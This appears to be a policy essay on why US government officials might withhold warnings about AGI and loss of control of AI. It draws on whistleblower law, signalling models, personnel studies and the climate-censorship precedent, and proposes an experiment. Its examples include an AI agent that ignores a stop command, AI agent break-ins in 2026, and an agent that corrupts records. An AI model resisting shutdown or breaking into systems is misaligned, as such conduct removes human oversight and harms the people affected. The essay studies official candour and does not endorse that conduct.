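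The administration has used this power widely. In March 2025 Trump revoked the clearances of prominent opponents, including Jake Sullivan, who had warned of an AI catastrophe. In August, Gabbard revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials, accusing them of conduct such as politicising or leaking intelligence. One was Vinh Nguyen, a senior data scientist at the National Security Agency who worked on AI. Neither man appears to have lost his clearance because of his views on AI, but other specialists would have noticed that Nguyen's technical expertise did not protect him.

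Managers can also stop inviting an official to meetings or sending her drafts, which leaves no formal decision to challenge.

An official who leaves government may still do well. Kelly went from AISI to Anthropic, and AI companies pay far more than the civil service. Technical experts therefore risk less by raising a warning than, say, an infantry officer whose skills are harder to sell. But their warnings can also be less credible, because colleagues may suspect that they are hoping for a job at an AI company. Burns's experience suggests that someone who takes such a job may then find it hard to return to government.

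### What whistleblower law covers

The Whistleblower Protection Act protects most career officials, including those on probation, from punishment for certain disclosures. It covers evidence of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The official can be wrong, but must reasonably believe that the disclosure shows one of these problems. The act does not cover disagreement with a lawful policy unless the disclosure also reveals one of them.

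Courts have had to decide what makes a danger "specific". Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told The Washington Post in 2003 that a shortage of officers was making parks and roads around the capital less safe. On one parkway, she said, accidents had increased and two officers were on patrol instead of the recommended four. Her department dismissed her. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered three factors in deciding whether the danger she described was specific.

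- Likelihood matters because the law does not protect a warning of harm that could occur only in speculative or improbable conditions.
- Timing matters because harm in the near future is more specific than harm in the distant future.
- The nature of the harm determines whether the danger is substantial.

Chambers got her job back in 2011. She had been able to point to a particular road, a number of officers and accidents already happening.

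A general warning about AGI would probably fail this test. Human extinction is as substantial as a danger can be, but the law also requires the danger to be specific, so severity can't make up for a low or unknown probability. Experts disagree widely about the odds, and an official whose memo says only that a future AI might escape human control would be relying on a court to side with her.

The engineer whose AI agent ignored a stop command would have a better case if she kept to the test. If the Pentagon planned to let the agent manage fuel supplies at a base next month, she could report how often it ignored the command and what would happen if it did so there. If she added that more capable agents may one day resist all human control, that statement would be much less likely to be protected and the most likely to get her called a "doomer".

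Officials can now cite the break-ins of 2026, which makes some warnings about AI agents less speculative. But the agents involved belonged to private companies. The Merit Systems Protection Board held in *Covington v. Department of the Interior* (2023) that disclosing wrongdoing by an outside body is protected only if the wrongdoing implicates the government's interests and good name. An official would therefore be better protected for disclosing that her agency is ignoring a dangerous model than for disclosing that a company has built one. Courts do not yet appear to have applied any of these rules to warnings about losing control of AI.

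### Free speech at work

The First Amendment gives little protection to an official who gives a warning as part of her job. Richard Ceballos, a prosecutor in Los Angeles, wrote a memo questioning the accuracy of a sworn statement that police had used to get a search warrant. He said his superiors retaliated by reassigning him and denying him a promotion. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court ruled against him 5–4, holding that public employees who speak as part of their official duties are not speaking as citizens.

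Courts therefore don't apply to an internal memo the balancing test that Judge Lin described in the Anthropic case, which weighs an employee's rights against the government's interests. They may apply it if the official writes a newspaper article on her own time. So the Constitution may give more protection to an official who warns the public than to one who warns her boss. Whistleblower law partly corrects this, because since 2012 it has expressly covered disclosures employees make in the course of their duties. The justices in *Garcetti* left open whether their rule applied to teaching and scholarship, which is one reason Kalkstein's case is important.

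### Military and intelligence channels

A separate whistleblower law protects officers who report a substantial and specific danger to an inspector general, a member of Congress or their chain of command, and inspectors general investigate complaints of reprisal. Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025, so officers may doubt how independent the successors are. Officers also have less freedom than civilians to criticise in public. A commissioned officer can be court-martialled for using contemptuous words about the president, so one who publicly mocked the "hoax" posts would risk prosecution as well as a bad performance report.

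The Whistleblower Protection Act excludes the main intelligence agencies. Other laws protect their employees if they take a concern to a supervisor, an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees. To send Congress a classified complaint of "urgent concern", an analyst must show a serious problem with an intelligence activity, and the law excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters". An analyst whose superiors cut a paragraph about AGI from an assessment could also go to an ombudsman for analytic standards. She would have a good complaint if they cut it to please the White House, but not if they thought her evidence was poor.

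### Costs and rewards under each administration

By May 2025 David Sacks was calling the network of "AI doomers" "committed leftists" and "Trump haters", according to Mint's *The AI CEO fighting Trump over the future of technology*. AFP's *Effective Altruism* reported that in autumn 2026 many in the administration thought effective altruism fuelled exaggerated fears about AI. By then some officials also had to be careful about their wording. On 23 October the Marine Corps told its personnel to write "Super Intelligence", and three weeks later the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

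In the table, "documented" means that a law, an official statement or a published report supports the entry. An "inferred" entry is a judgement about how those facts would affect someone who warned about loss of control.

| | Under Biden | In 2025 | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official opening for the subject | Order covered models that evade human control (documented) | No specific task, but the Action Plan proposed research on AI control (documented) | Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on model control (documented) |
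| Attitude of leaders | President's order treated it as a security risk (documented) | Sacks called "doomers" leftists and "Trump haters" (documented) | Trump called an AI takeover a "hoax" (documented) |
| Job security | Usual protections for most career officials (documented) | Threat to AISI's probationary staff, motive unclear (documented) | About 8,000 senior career posts at will (documented) |
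| Nearest AI personnel case | Paul Christiano appointed to AISI despite reported staff objections (documented) | Kelly left AISI without publicly alleging pressure (documented) | Burns lost the CAISI post in April; Anthropic link reported but unconfirmed (documented) |
| Likely reward for a specific test result | Attention from AISI and the White House (inferred) | Some attention, if framed as reliability or security (inferred) | Attention from the Force, especially after the break-ins (inferred) |
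| Likely cost of a broad AGI warning | Doubts among colleagues about scientific rigour (inferred) | Suspicion of ties to Anthropic or Democrats (inferred) | Suspicion of disloyalty, with removal easiest for appointees and at-will officials (inferred) |

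## How the label changes the decision to raise a warning

An official who expects no formal penalty may still have a reason to keep quiet. When she warns that people could lose control of an AI system, her superior learns something about the system but also draws a conclusion about her. If he decides that she is a "doomer", he may discount whatever she tells him afterwards. Economists have studied when this would lead an honest adviser to censor herself, withholding what she knows without being ordered to. Their models cannot measure how many officials stay silent, but they help explain which warnings are most likely to be withheld and which remedies might work.

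### An adviser who wants to be believed

In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) models an adviser who knows more than the decision maker she serves. One of his examples is a Cold War analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba but did not want to seem soft on communism. The model also fits an official who has evidence about an AI system. Each of its two rounds goes as follows.

1. A danger is either real or not, with equal odds. The adviser receives information about it that is usually right, but not always.
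2. She either warns or reassures the decision maker, who cannot check what she saw.
3. He decides how strongly to act, and then learns whether the danger was real.
4. He revises his opinion of the adviser. She may be honest, in which case she wants exactly what he wants, or biased, in which case she wants the strongest possible action whatever the facts.

Since biased advisers warn more often than honest ones, any warning makes an adviser look more likely to be biased, even if it proves correct. Suppose her information is right three times in four, biased advisers always warn, and the decision maker starts 80% sure she is honest. By Morris's formulas, his confidence falls to 50% if she warns and is wrong, and to 75% if she warns and is right. It falls even when she is right because an honest adviser would miss a real danger a quarter of the time, while a biased one would always warn of it.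 If she reassures him, he becomes certain she is honest, even if she is wrong.

The honest adviser wants the decision maker to believe her in the second round, so she has a reason to give false reassurance in the first. Her motive can be entirely public-spirited, with no concern for promotion or dismissal, since she gives up influence over this decision to have more over the next. Morris proved that if the later decision matters enough relative to the present one, her advice in the first round conveys no information. When honest advisers often give false reassurance, the decision maker learns to ignore it, so each further lie does less damage and becomes easier to justify.

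An official who thought a catastrophe was imminent would probably speak anyway, because that decision would matter more to her than any later one. Silence is more likely when the signs are small and early, such as a single test in which an AI agent ignored a command to stop. An engineer might reasonably keep quiet about one odd result so that her superior will listen when she has something more serious to report. But if several engineers do the same, their superior won't learn that the odd results form a pattern.

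Morris also described a harmless version of the problem, in which speakers choose safer words and listeners still understand them. Calling the ignored command an "operational risk" would be harmless only if the engineer's superior understood that the fault might get worse in more capable models.

### Why the suspicion can be reasonable

The superior in this model, who is neither a bully nor a partisan, may have good grounds for judging people by what they say. Loury's *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse* (1994) explained why, and Morris built on that argument. The members most faithful to a group's values are usually also those who most want to stay in good standing, so if the group shuns anyone who says certain things, they will avoid saying them. Someone who says them anyway is therefore less likely than average to share the group's values.

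Loury compared moderates' silence to Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good. People keep their valuable coins and spend the debased ones, and moderates likewise "hoard" their opinions for fear that listeners will mistake them for zealots. If moderate officials stopped mentioning loss of control, a superior might hear about it only from people who were certain of disaster. He would be wrong to conclude from this that only extremists worried about it.

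Superiors also benefit from watching for bias. Morris found that biased advisers may exaggerate less when they have a reputation to protect, and that the decision maker may learn whom to trust. A president who thinks some officials raise false alarms about AI therefore has good reason to keep track of them. But if his suspicion becomes strong enough to silence honest advisers too, he loses both benefits, because he can no longer learn anything from their advice.

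### A worked example

The following example simplifies Morris's model and uses only invented numbers to illustrate the mechanism. It does not estimate anything about the real civil service.

Imagine 1,000 officials. A share *b* of them, 10%, always warn about loss of control, whatever the evidence. In this example, "doomers" means only these officials. The other 900 warn only when they see real evidence, which happens with probability *p*, also 10%. So 100 doomers and 90 others warn. A superior who hears a warning and knows nothing else about the speaker can estimate the chance that the speaker is a doomer as follows.

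*estimate = b / (b + (1 − b)p)*

This gives 100 out of 190, or 53%. Before the warning, the superior would have put the chance at 10%.

If half of the honest officials stay silent, only 45 give a warning, and the estimate rises to 100 out of 145, or 69%. Their silence makes speaking more damaging for the honest officials who still warn. If visible incidents instead raise *p* to 50% and nobody stays silent, 450 honest officials give a warning and the estimate falls to 18%.

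An official raises a warning if its expected benefit, *B*, is greater than her expected loss. *B* is the good she thinks a better decision would do, multiplied by the chance that her warning leads to that decision. Her expected loss is *L*, the loss she would suffer if her superior were certain she was a doomer, multiplied by the probability he assigns to her being one. The table gives the *B* she would need under mild, moderate and severe penalties.

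| Situation | Superior's estimate | Benefit needed if *L* = 2 | If *L* = 10 | If *L* = 20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Evidence is rare and all honest officials speak | 53% | 1.1 | 5.3 | 10.5 |
| Evidence is rare and half of them stay silent | 69% | 1.4 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| Evidence is common and all of them speak | 18% | 0.4 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

Silence can spread until no honest official gives a warning. Suppose *L* is 10, and half of the honest officials expect a benefit of 5 from a warning while the other half expect 6. The expected loss from warning starts at 5.3, so the first half keep quiet. Their silence raises the expected loss to 6.9, so the second half keep quiet too. Only doomers now give warnings, so the superior puts the chance that a person who warns is a doomer at 100%, and an honest official who spoke up would lose the full 10.

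The break-ins by AI agents in summer 2026 would have raised *p* for warnings about agents, though probably not for forecasts about AGI. In the table, common evidence more than offsets a doubling of the penalty from 10 to 20, since the benefit needed falls from 5.3 to 3.6. But this assumes that honest officials are already speaking. If they have all stopped, the superior will still take the next warning as a sign that the official is a doomer, however much evidence there is. A public incident may lead officials to speak again because the superior can see for himself why a sensible person would be worried.

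A partisan label can also reduce *B*. In the lecture *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason*, Loury (2026) argued that polarisation makes listeners harder to persuade and raises the penalty for offending them. An official who would do 12 units of good by changing her superior's mind has a *B* of 6 if she has an even chance of succeeding. If his politics cut that chance to one in four, her *B* falls to 3, and she may keep quiet even though the penalty has not changed.

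### What a change of government does

*L* depends on who is in power. It was probably lower under Biden than in late 2026, when the president was calling an AI takeover a hoax, though nobody has measured it under either president. It could become a gain if a future administration promoted people who seemed alarmed about AI.

Suppose an honest official gains 4 if her superior is certain she is a doomer, and proportionally less if the superior is less sure, but loses 1 through a guilty conscience and extra work when she warns without evidence. At the original estimate of 53%, such a warning would gain her 2.1, which is more than she loses. Other officials would do the same until warnings became so common that the estimate fell to 25% and the gain equalled the loss. Honest officials would then be warning a third of the time, although they had real evidence only a tenth of the time.

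The reward in this example shrinks as false alarms increase, because they make it harder to tell who is a doomer. A penalty, however, grows stronger as honest people fall silent. An alarmed administration might also suspect anyone who gave reassurance of being an accelerationist or a friend of the AI companies. The original formula would then apply to reassurance, and officials who had found a model safe would keep quiet.

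Career officials also have to consider the next president. Suppose the engineer writes her memo in late 2026, and doing so leaves her 5.3 worse off. A new president in January 2029 might reward early warnings, which she thinks would be worth 8 to her. If she sees a 50% chance that such a president wins, and a 50% chance that she will still be in a post where it matters, her expected gain is only 2. The warning still leaves her 3.3 worse off. The chance of still being in post is presumably lower for the roughly 8,000 career officials whom the president can now dismiss at will.

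For someone with twenty years left in government, such gains and losses probably won't cancel out as the parties alternate, because a dismissed official cannot collect the gains. Loury also pointed out that a label can last long after the events that prompted it, which makes people especially careful early on. The safest course over a whole career may be to avoid any recognisable position. Officials would then understate the danger under one president and leave exaggerations uncorrected under the next.

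Morris considered a new decision maker who cannot see the adviser's past advice. The adviser then has no reputation to protect and can tell the truth. A change of president does not give officials this fresh start if their memos remain on file. The engineer could warn her superior orally instead, but if an accident followed, she would have no proof that she had warned anyone.

### Agreement with the boss, and resignation

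A superior can also distort advice without suspecting anyone of bias. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) found that workers whose employers evaluate them subjectively have an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains that a boss who wants an employee to work hard on an estimate has only his own rougher estimate to check it against. He therefore rewards her for coming close to his figure, which gives her a reason to spend her time finding out what he thinks.

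Overcoming Bias objects that a boss in this position should hide his opinion, whereas real bosses with yes-men usually make theirs clear. One explanation it offers is that a boss has his own boss, who judges him by whether his staff agree with him. That seems closer to government, where every manager could see what the president thought from his posts.

In Prendergast's model, an official who works for a worried superior would exaggerate the danger of AI to please him. In Morris's model, she might understate it even to an open-minded superior, to avoid seeming biased. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) replied to Prendergast in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can make a worker both diligent and truthful. Such a contract would be hard to write for forecasts about loss of control, because it may take many years to learn who was right.

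An official can also leave. In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, Hirschman (1970) distinguished leaving an organisation ("exit") from staying and trying to put things right ("voice"). He observed that an organisation has less capacity for voice when its most valuable members leave. In the worked example, if half of the honest officials left for jobs at AI companies, the superior's estimate would rise to 69%, the same as if they had stayed and kept quiet.

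Hirschman also noted that American officials were extremely reluctant to resign in protest. In a later essay, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1974), he wrote that this kind of exit had fallen into "excessive disuse". An unexplained resignation is a poor substitute for a warning because it conveys so little. When Chris Fall left CAISI in July 2026 and the administration gave no reason, outsiders could not tell whether he was unhappy about anything.

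### Conditions that make silence less likely

Morris's result depends on the adviser having "soft" information, which she cannot prove, such as an expert's judgement. If she could prove afterwards what she had seen, concern for her reputation would encourage her to tell the truth. A forecast that more capable agents will resist human control is soft, while the log of an agent ignoring a stop command is hard evidence, at least for a superior willing to read it and able to understand it. The model therefore implies that officials would report incidents but not what those incidents might mean for the future, even if no one in government were partisan.

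Some officials will speak out of duty. Morris acknowledged that an adviser who likes telling the truth for its own sake is harder to silence, and Hirschman argued that when the public interest is at stake, some people experience speaking up as a benefit instead of a burden. In the worked example, if a third of the honest officials spoke whatever the consequences and the rest kept quiet, the superior's estimate would reach 77% instead of 100%. But each honest official who spoke would lose 7.7 by doing so, more than if their colleagues had joined them.

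Superiors may also suspect bias in either direction. Morris found that an adviser who might be seen as either a doomer or an accelerationist can safely tell the truth when she can only warn or reassure. When advisers can report many levels of risk, however, their answers tend to bunch in the middle, so many officials asked to rate the danger from one to ten might answer five.

A warning from several people is harder to dismiss. Suppose two officials have access to the same evidence, and whether one is a doomer doesn't depend on whether the other is. Both will warn if the evidence is real (10% of the time) or if there is none but both are doomers (another 0.9%). If both warn, the superior's estimate of the chance that each is a doomer falls from 53% to 17%. It would fall much less if he thought they belonged to the same circle of effective altruists.

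Officials can also be harder to punish when many of them object together. In April 1970 about 250 State Department employees signed a statement against the bombing of Cambodia, according to AFSA's *The State of Dissent in the Foreign Service*. President Nixon wanted to fire them, but the department resisted and they kept their jobs. Organising such a statement is risky, though, because the first official to suggest it has to reveal her opinion to colleagues before she knows theirs.

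Assigning the task also removes the suspicion. If a superior tells every member of a team to assess loss of control, he learns nothing about an official's motives when she raises it. His estimate stays at 10%, and with an *L* of 10 her expected loss from raising the subject falls from 5.3 to 1. An alarming answer could still count against her, but less so if everyone had to follow the same test procedure. Congress assigned this kind of task to senior Pentagon leaders when it ordered them to study AGI and people's ability to override AI.

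The person who gets such a task may lose some influence in exchange for the protection. City Ethics, a website on local government ethics, describes an "official dissenter" whose job is to disagree with the majority. By accepting that role, she agrees to keep the process secret and can no longer threaten to resign and tell the public. Colleagues may also discount her objections because they expect them.

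Loury also suggested permanent analytic units for subjects on which candour is risky. They would answer factual questions without recommending policy, and publish under the institution's name so that readers could not attribute a finding to one person. The government's AI testing centre could do this for the risk of losing control of AI, but it would first have to resume publishing its test reports.

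## What studies of government show about officials who stay silent

There is little direct evidence that officials keep quiet about AGI or loss of control. Better research exists on how career officials behave under presidents of the other party, and on government scientists who avoided the words "climate change". It suggests that most officials stay in their jobs and that some watch their language without being ordered to. But officials who find the AI scenarios unconvincing will also say nothing about them, and outsiders can't distinguish them from officials who are holding back.

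### What officials have said about AI

Several former officials have described caution inside the government. Michael Garcia spoke of a fear of getting ahead of the president, and others told Sanger and Volz about White House staff who were unwilling to cross Trump. A former Commerce Department official told Axios (*How AI safety is dying in government*, 2025) that cutting AI safety staff would weaken Lutnick's own influence over AI policy.

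None of these remarks comes from an official describing how she dropped or reworded her own concern about AGI or loss of control. The Commerce official criticised the department's leaders, and Garcia talked about policymakers. The account of White House staff comes closest, but it is second-hand and about policy proposals, whereas the engineer whose AI agent ignored a stop command has a test result to report.

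Equally few career officials have said they raised these subjects freely. Jake Sullivan and Lina Khan talked openly about catastrophe, but both were Biden appointees, so their experience is a poor guide to what a civil servant could say under Trump.

Other officials may have given fuller accounts. Those with the most to tell, such as intelligence analysts and people who test models in classified programmes, are the least free to give interviews. A frightened official would avoid speaking on the record, and one who had never felt pressure would have little reason to mention it, so a lack of testimony is weak evidence either way.

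### Who stays and who leaves

If presidents regularly punished career officials for belonging to the wrong party, personnel records should show signs of it. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) matched the records of almost two million federal employees from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. For 15 states that do not record voters' parties, it used a data company's estimates, which the company claims are at least 85% accurate.

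Political appointees were 49 percentage points more likely to be Democrats under a Democratic president than under a Republican one, while the share of Democrats among career officials hardly changed. Officials' pay and their chances of a transfer out of Washington did not depend noticeably on whether their party held the White House. The main exception was hiring for the career Senior Executive Service, the top layer of the civil service, where each president's party had a small advantage.

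These results count against the idea that officials of the other party usually suffer for their affiliation. But the researchers measured party rather than views on AI, and an official who fears losing control of AI may be a Republican. Researchers would also find few penalties if officials avoided trouble by keeping quiet. Personnel records also miss some kinds of pressure. Nixon's White House gave appointees a manual on getting rid of unwanted career executives, which advised talking to the executive without witnesses. A resignation after such a meeting would look voluntary in the data. The data also end before Trump made about 8,000 senior career officials easier to dismiss.

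Some officials leave without being forced out. Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016), in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government*, analysed the careers of 3.5 million federal employees between 1988 and 2011. About 7.7% of career senior executives left the government in most years, but 9.3% left in the first year of a new administration, or about 110 extra departures from a group of 7,000.

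The researchers also used experts' ratings to classify agencies as liberal, moderate or conservative. Senior executives were more likely to leave when their agency's outlook clashed with the president's, mainly during his first three years. The largest estimate is for executives who face a new president, work in an agency whose outlook he doesn't share, and handle a subject he rarely mentions in his State of the Union speeches. About 25.9% of them would leave within three years, nearly a third more than the 19.8% of executives with none of these disadvantages. About three-quarters would still be in government.

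Bolton and colleagues found that officials were less likely to leave when the president emphasised their field, perhaps because they had more chance of influencing policy. Trump talks about AI a great deal, so an official who is worried about it may have a reason to stay, even under a president who calls her fears a hoax.

Officials just below the senior executives were slightly less likely to leave in a new president's first year. The researchers suggest that departing senior executives left openings for promotion. If so, ambitious officials at this level would gain most from pleasing the new leadership just as it was deciding what it wanted to hear. This is an inference, since the study did not measure what officials said at work.

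Officials who stay in government can still object to its policies. Bolton and colleagues cite earlier research on the Reagan administration, when many career officials stayed despite disagreeing with the president's policies. Some argued against the changes, and others carried them out.

### Less effort under the other party's president

Spenkuch and colleagues also asked whether officials do worse work under a president of the other party. They studied procurement officers, who buy services and building work for the government, because researchers can compare a contract's planned cost with its final cost. They analysed about 1.08 million contracts handled by 15,187 officers between 2004 and 2019.

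The researchers compared each officer's contracts under one president with the same officer's contracts under the next, allowing for changes that affected everyone. Comparing Democrats with Republicans directly could mislead, because the two groups may do different jobs in different agencies.

The average contract cost 18.6% more than planned. When the officer and the president belonged to different parties, the overrun was larger by about 1% of the contract's original price, or 6% of the average overrun. The effect was similar for officers of both parties and larger for contracts worth at least $25,000, which tend to be more complex.

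The researchers found no sign that managers gave these officers harder contracts or promoted them less often for good work. They suspect morale was the cause. In a government survey with about 5.6 million responses, employees who were more likely to be Democrats reported making more effort under Democratic presidents. The evidence about morale is only suggestive, however, because the survey did not ask about party and the researchers had to estimate it from each person's sex, minority status and department.

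Buying office repairs is very different from warning about AI, but a warning also takes effort that nobody requires. The engineer has to write up her result, answer objections and chase a reply. If she thinks the administration will ignore her, she may stay silent out of discouragement, which others could mistake for fear. Spenkuch and colleagues also found that employees reported slightly more trust and better feedback from supervisors when they were more likely to share the president's party.

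These findings cannot show how many warnings officials have withheld. Neither study covers the Defense Department, and the personnel data in both leave out some other sensitive posts, where officials are most likely to encounter dangerous AI.

### What happened with climate change

Climate change is the closest comparison, because officials had to describe a danger that their president dismissed. Rod Schoonover was a senior analyst in the State Department's intelligence bureau. In June 2019 the White House kept his written testimony on climate and security out of the record of a congressional hearing. According to Eos' *Trump Administration Suppressed Science, Climate Analyst Charges*, he resigned on 12 July and accused the administration of suppressing science.

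Officials from three White House offices, including the National Security Council, objected to the testimony on climate change, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported. The dispute was mainly about five pages of science-based material on threats to national security, such as instability caused by water shortages, according to Axios' *White House blocks testimony on climate change for not following administration's views* (2019).

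In an email quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The White House Suppressed Science from Congressional Testimony*, a White House official objected that an analyst's testimony "focuses heavily on the science" and reflected neither the intelligence agencies' agreed position nor the administration's. An administration can reasonably stop one analyst from appearing to speak for every intelligence agency. Blocking him because it disagrees with him is much harder to justify, since his job is to report what the evidence supports.

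Schoonover wrote what he thought and the White House blocked it, so he did not censor himself. His colleagues may have learned to leave such pages out, but his case alone does not establish that they did. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that senior military and intelligence officials were still warning about climate change even though Trump rejected their view.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has more direct evidence of self-censorship. In February and March 2018, it worked with Iowa State University to survey scientists at 16 civilian agencies. Of those who responded, 18% said they had been asked to omit the phrase "climate change" from their work, and 20% said they had censored themselves on the subject. Government Executive's *Federal Scientists Feel Stymied by Censorship, Politicization, and Departures* (2018) describes the 20% as an additional group, but the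 two groups may overlap, so adding the percentages could count some scientists twice.

The problem was worse in some agencies. At the National Park Service, 47% had been asked to omit the phrase. At the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the US Geological Survey, more than 30% avoided it without explicit orders, E&E News reported. Officials had also seen that speaking could bring trouble, because the Interior Department had made the head of Joshua Tree National Park fly to Washington over a tweet about climate. Publicly reprimanding one person takes an administration little effort, and many others will hear about it.

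The survey's main weakness is its low response rate. *A Survey of Federal Scientists* (Larson and Connor, 2018) reports that only 4,211 of 63,126 eligible scientists, or 6.7%, took part. The rate ranged from 2% at the Census Bureau to 19% at the Geological Survey. In *We Surveyed Thousands of Federal Scientists*, Carter (2018) acknowledged that the overall rate was lower than usual for the group's surveys.

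The figures may be too high, because scientists with a grievance had more reason to respond, or too low, because frightened scientists had a reason to delete the invitation. Some people told the organisers they needed a supervisor's permission, and others said their agency did not allow unofficial surveys.

The 20% of participants who reported censoring themselves would be about 840 people. If every scientist who did not respond had spoken freely, the true share would be only 1.3%. That assumption is extreme, but the data cannot rule it out. The survey is good evidence that hundreds of government scientists reported censoring themselves, but it does not give a reliable estimate of how common this was.

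The differences between agencies may be more useful than the overall figure. Scientists at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) reported much less political pressure than those at the EPA, even though NOAA studies the climate. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Science under President Trump* (2018), NOAA's political leaders were less likely to interfere. If AI is similar, an official's department may affect their willingness to speak up as much as the president's posts do. Testers who answer to a sympathetic appointee might speak fairly freely while those in another department keep quiet.

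The Pentagon's position on climate has since reversed. In April 2021 Lloyd Austin, Biden's defence secretary, called the climate crisis an existential threat. In March 2025 Hegseth wrote that the department "does not do climate change crap". Anyone who had spent four years planning for floods and heat at military bases on Austin's orders now worked for a secretary who dismissed the subject. An officer who saw this might be reluctant to become known for any cause that the next secretary could reject, including AI risk.

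### How far the comparison holds

Democrats and Republicans had been divided over climate change for decades by the time Schoonover testified. The division over AI is newer and weaker. Many Republicans also fear AI, so a superior has less reason to assume that a worried official is a Democrat. In this respect, the climate comparison probably overstates the pressure on officials who warn about AI.

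Officials who warn about AI could be more vulnerable, however, because the science is less settled. Schoonover could cite a scientific consensus that human activity was warming the planet, but experts disagree about whether people will lose control of future AI systems. A superior can honestly cite that disagreement when cutting an official's paragraph predicting such a loss of control, and anyone who wants to cut it for political reasons can give the same explanation. The official would struggle to prove which reason was the real one.

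She may also have more allies, since Treasury Secretary Bessent reportedly shares some of her worries and the Super Intelligence Force has asked for work on model control. She could approach a sympathetic office if she knew where to find one.

The climate survey also left out defence and intelligence agencies, where secrecy and security clearances create different pressures. For these reasons, its 20% figure should not be used as an estimate for AI. The climate research supports the narrower conclusion that some government experts avoid a subject without being told to when they believe their leaders dislike it.

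### Officials who are simply unconvinced

Some officials probably stay silent about loss of control because they do not expect it to happen. An official who accepts the International AI Safety Report's judgement of current systems, and thinks longer-term forecasts are guesswork, has nothing urgent to report. Some NIST scientists may have taken this view in 2024, when the president wanted such risks evaluated.

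Other officials may stay silent because they think raising such warnings is someone else's job. A Treasury analyst who studies how AI could help criminals defraud banks might worry about AGI privately but never consider putting it in a report. Departments divide up work for good reasons, and a senior official who received speculative warnings from every office would soon stop reading them.

These explanations are at least as plausible as fear, and the existing evidence can't rule them out. They can also combine with fear. A person who would suffer for taking a danger seriously has a motive to find the evidence for it weak. She might then sincerely tell a researcher that she was unconvinced, although she would have judged the same evidence differently under another president.

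### A study that could separate belief from fear

Researchers could test these explanations with an experiment. They would randomly divide officials who work on AI or cybersecurity into three groups and give them all the same fictional test file. In the file, an AI agent ignores a command to stop, and the log contains evidence that more capable versions would be harder to control. Each official would then write a summary for a superior, and the researchers would record whether the official mentioned that risk.

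- The first group would sign their summaries.
- The second group would write anonymously.
- The third group would sign, but only after the superior had ordered everyone to assess loss of control.

The results should differ according to why officials usually stay silent.

| Main reason for silence | If officials write anonymously | If a superior orders an assessment |
|---|---|---|
| They are unconvinced | Little change | They discuss the risk but rate it low |
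| They think it is not their job | Little change | More of them report the risk |
| They fear the label | More of them report the risk | More of them report the risk |

Ordering officials to speak would not show whether they had stayed silent out of fear or because they thought the subject was not their job, since an order would remove both obstacles. Anonymity would help only those who were afraid. Discouraged officials would probably behave like those who think the subject is not their job.

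People may dislike signing their names to any bad news, so the researchers would also need a neutral comparison. Other officials would receive a file about an equally serious fault with no political associations, such as an agent that corrupts maintenance records. In an invented example, if anonymity raised reporting of the control problem from 30% to 50% and reporting of the corrupted records from 70% to 75%, the increases would be 20 points and 5 points. About 15 points would then be due to something specific to loss of control.

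Detecting an effect of that size would take many people. Chance alone could produce a difference of about 18 points with 100 officials in each of the four groups in this comparison, and about 9 points with 400 in each. The government may not have 1,600 suitable officials willing to take part, though fewer would be enough if each assessed both faults.

Researchers could also ask officials directly whether they had ever left an AI concern out of a report to protect their reputation. To make it safer to answer, each official would secretly toss a coin, say "yes" if it landed heads, and tell the truth if it landed tails, so nobody could tell whether a particular "yes" was an admission. If 60% of the officials said "yes", about 50 percentage points would be due to the coin. The other 10 would come from the half who answered truthfully, so the true share would be about 20%. With 1,000 officials,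 that estimate could be off by about six points in either direction.

Officials may behave differently when the file is real, so a second part of the study could follow the method of Spenkuch and colleagues and compare the same people's reports before and after a change of president. The researchers could use the original test logs to establish what each official knew. If the logs were similar but an official stopped mentioning future risks after the inauguration, she was probably adapting to the new leadership. She might have done so because her lawful duties had changed, so the researchers would need to compare her instructions too. They would also have to trace people who had left, since Bolton and colleagues found that senior executives are most likely to leave when the president changes.

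Who runs the survey would affect the answers. An advocacy group's 2018 survey of scientists had a response rate of only 7%, while the government's own employee survey averaged 47%. But the Office of Personnel Management runs the employee survey, and its director, Scott Kupor, helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, so officials might not trust it with this question. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, would be more independent of the president and could examine some classified files, though some officials might worry that helping it would look partisan.
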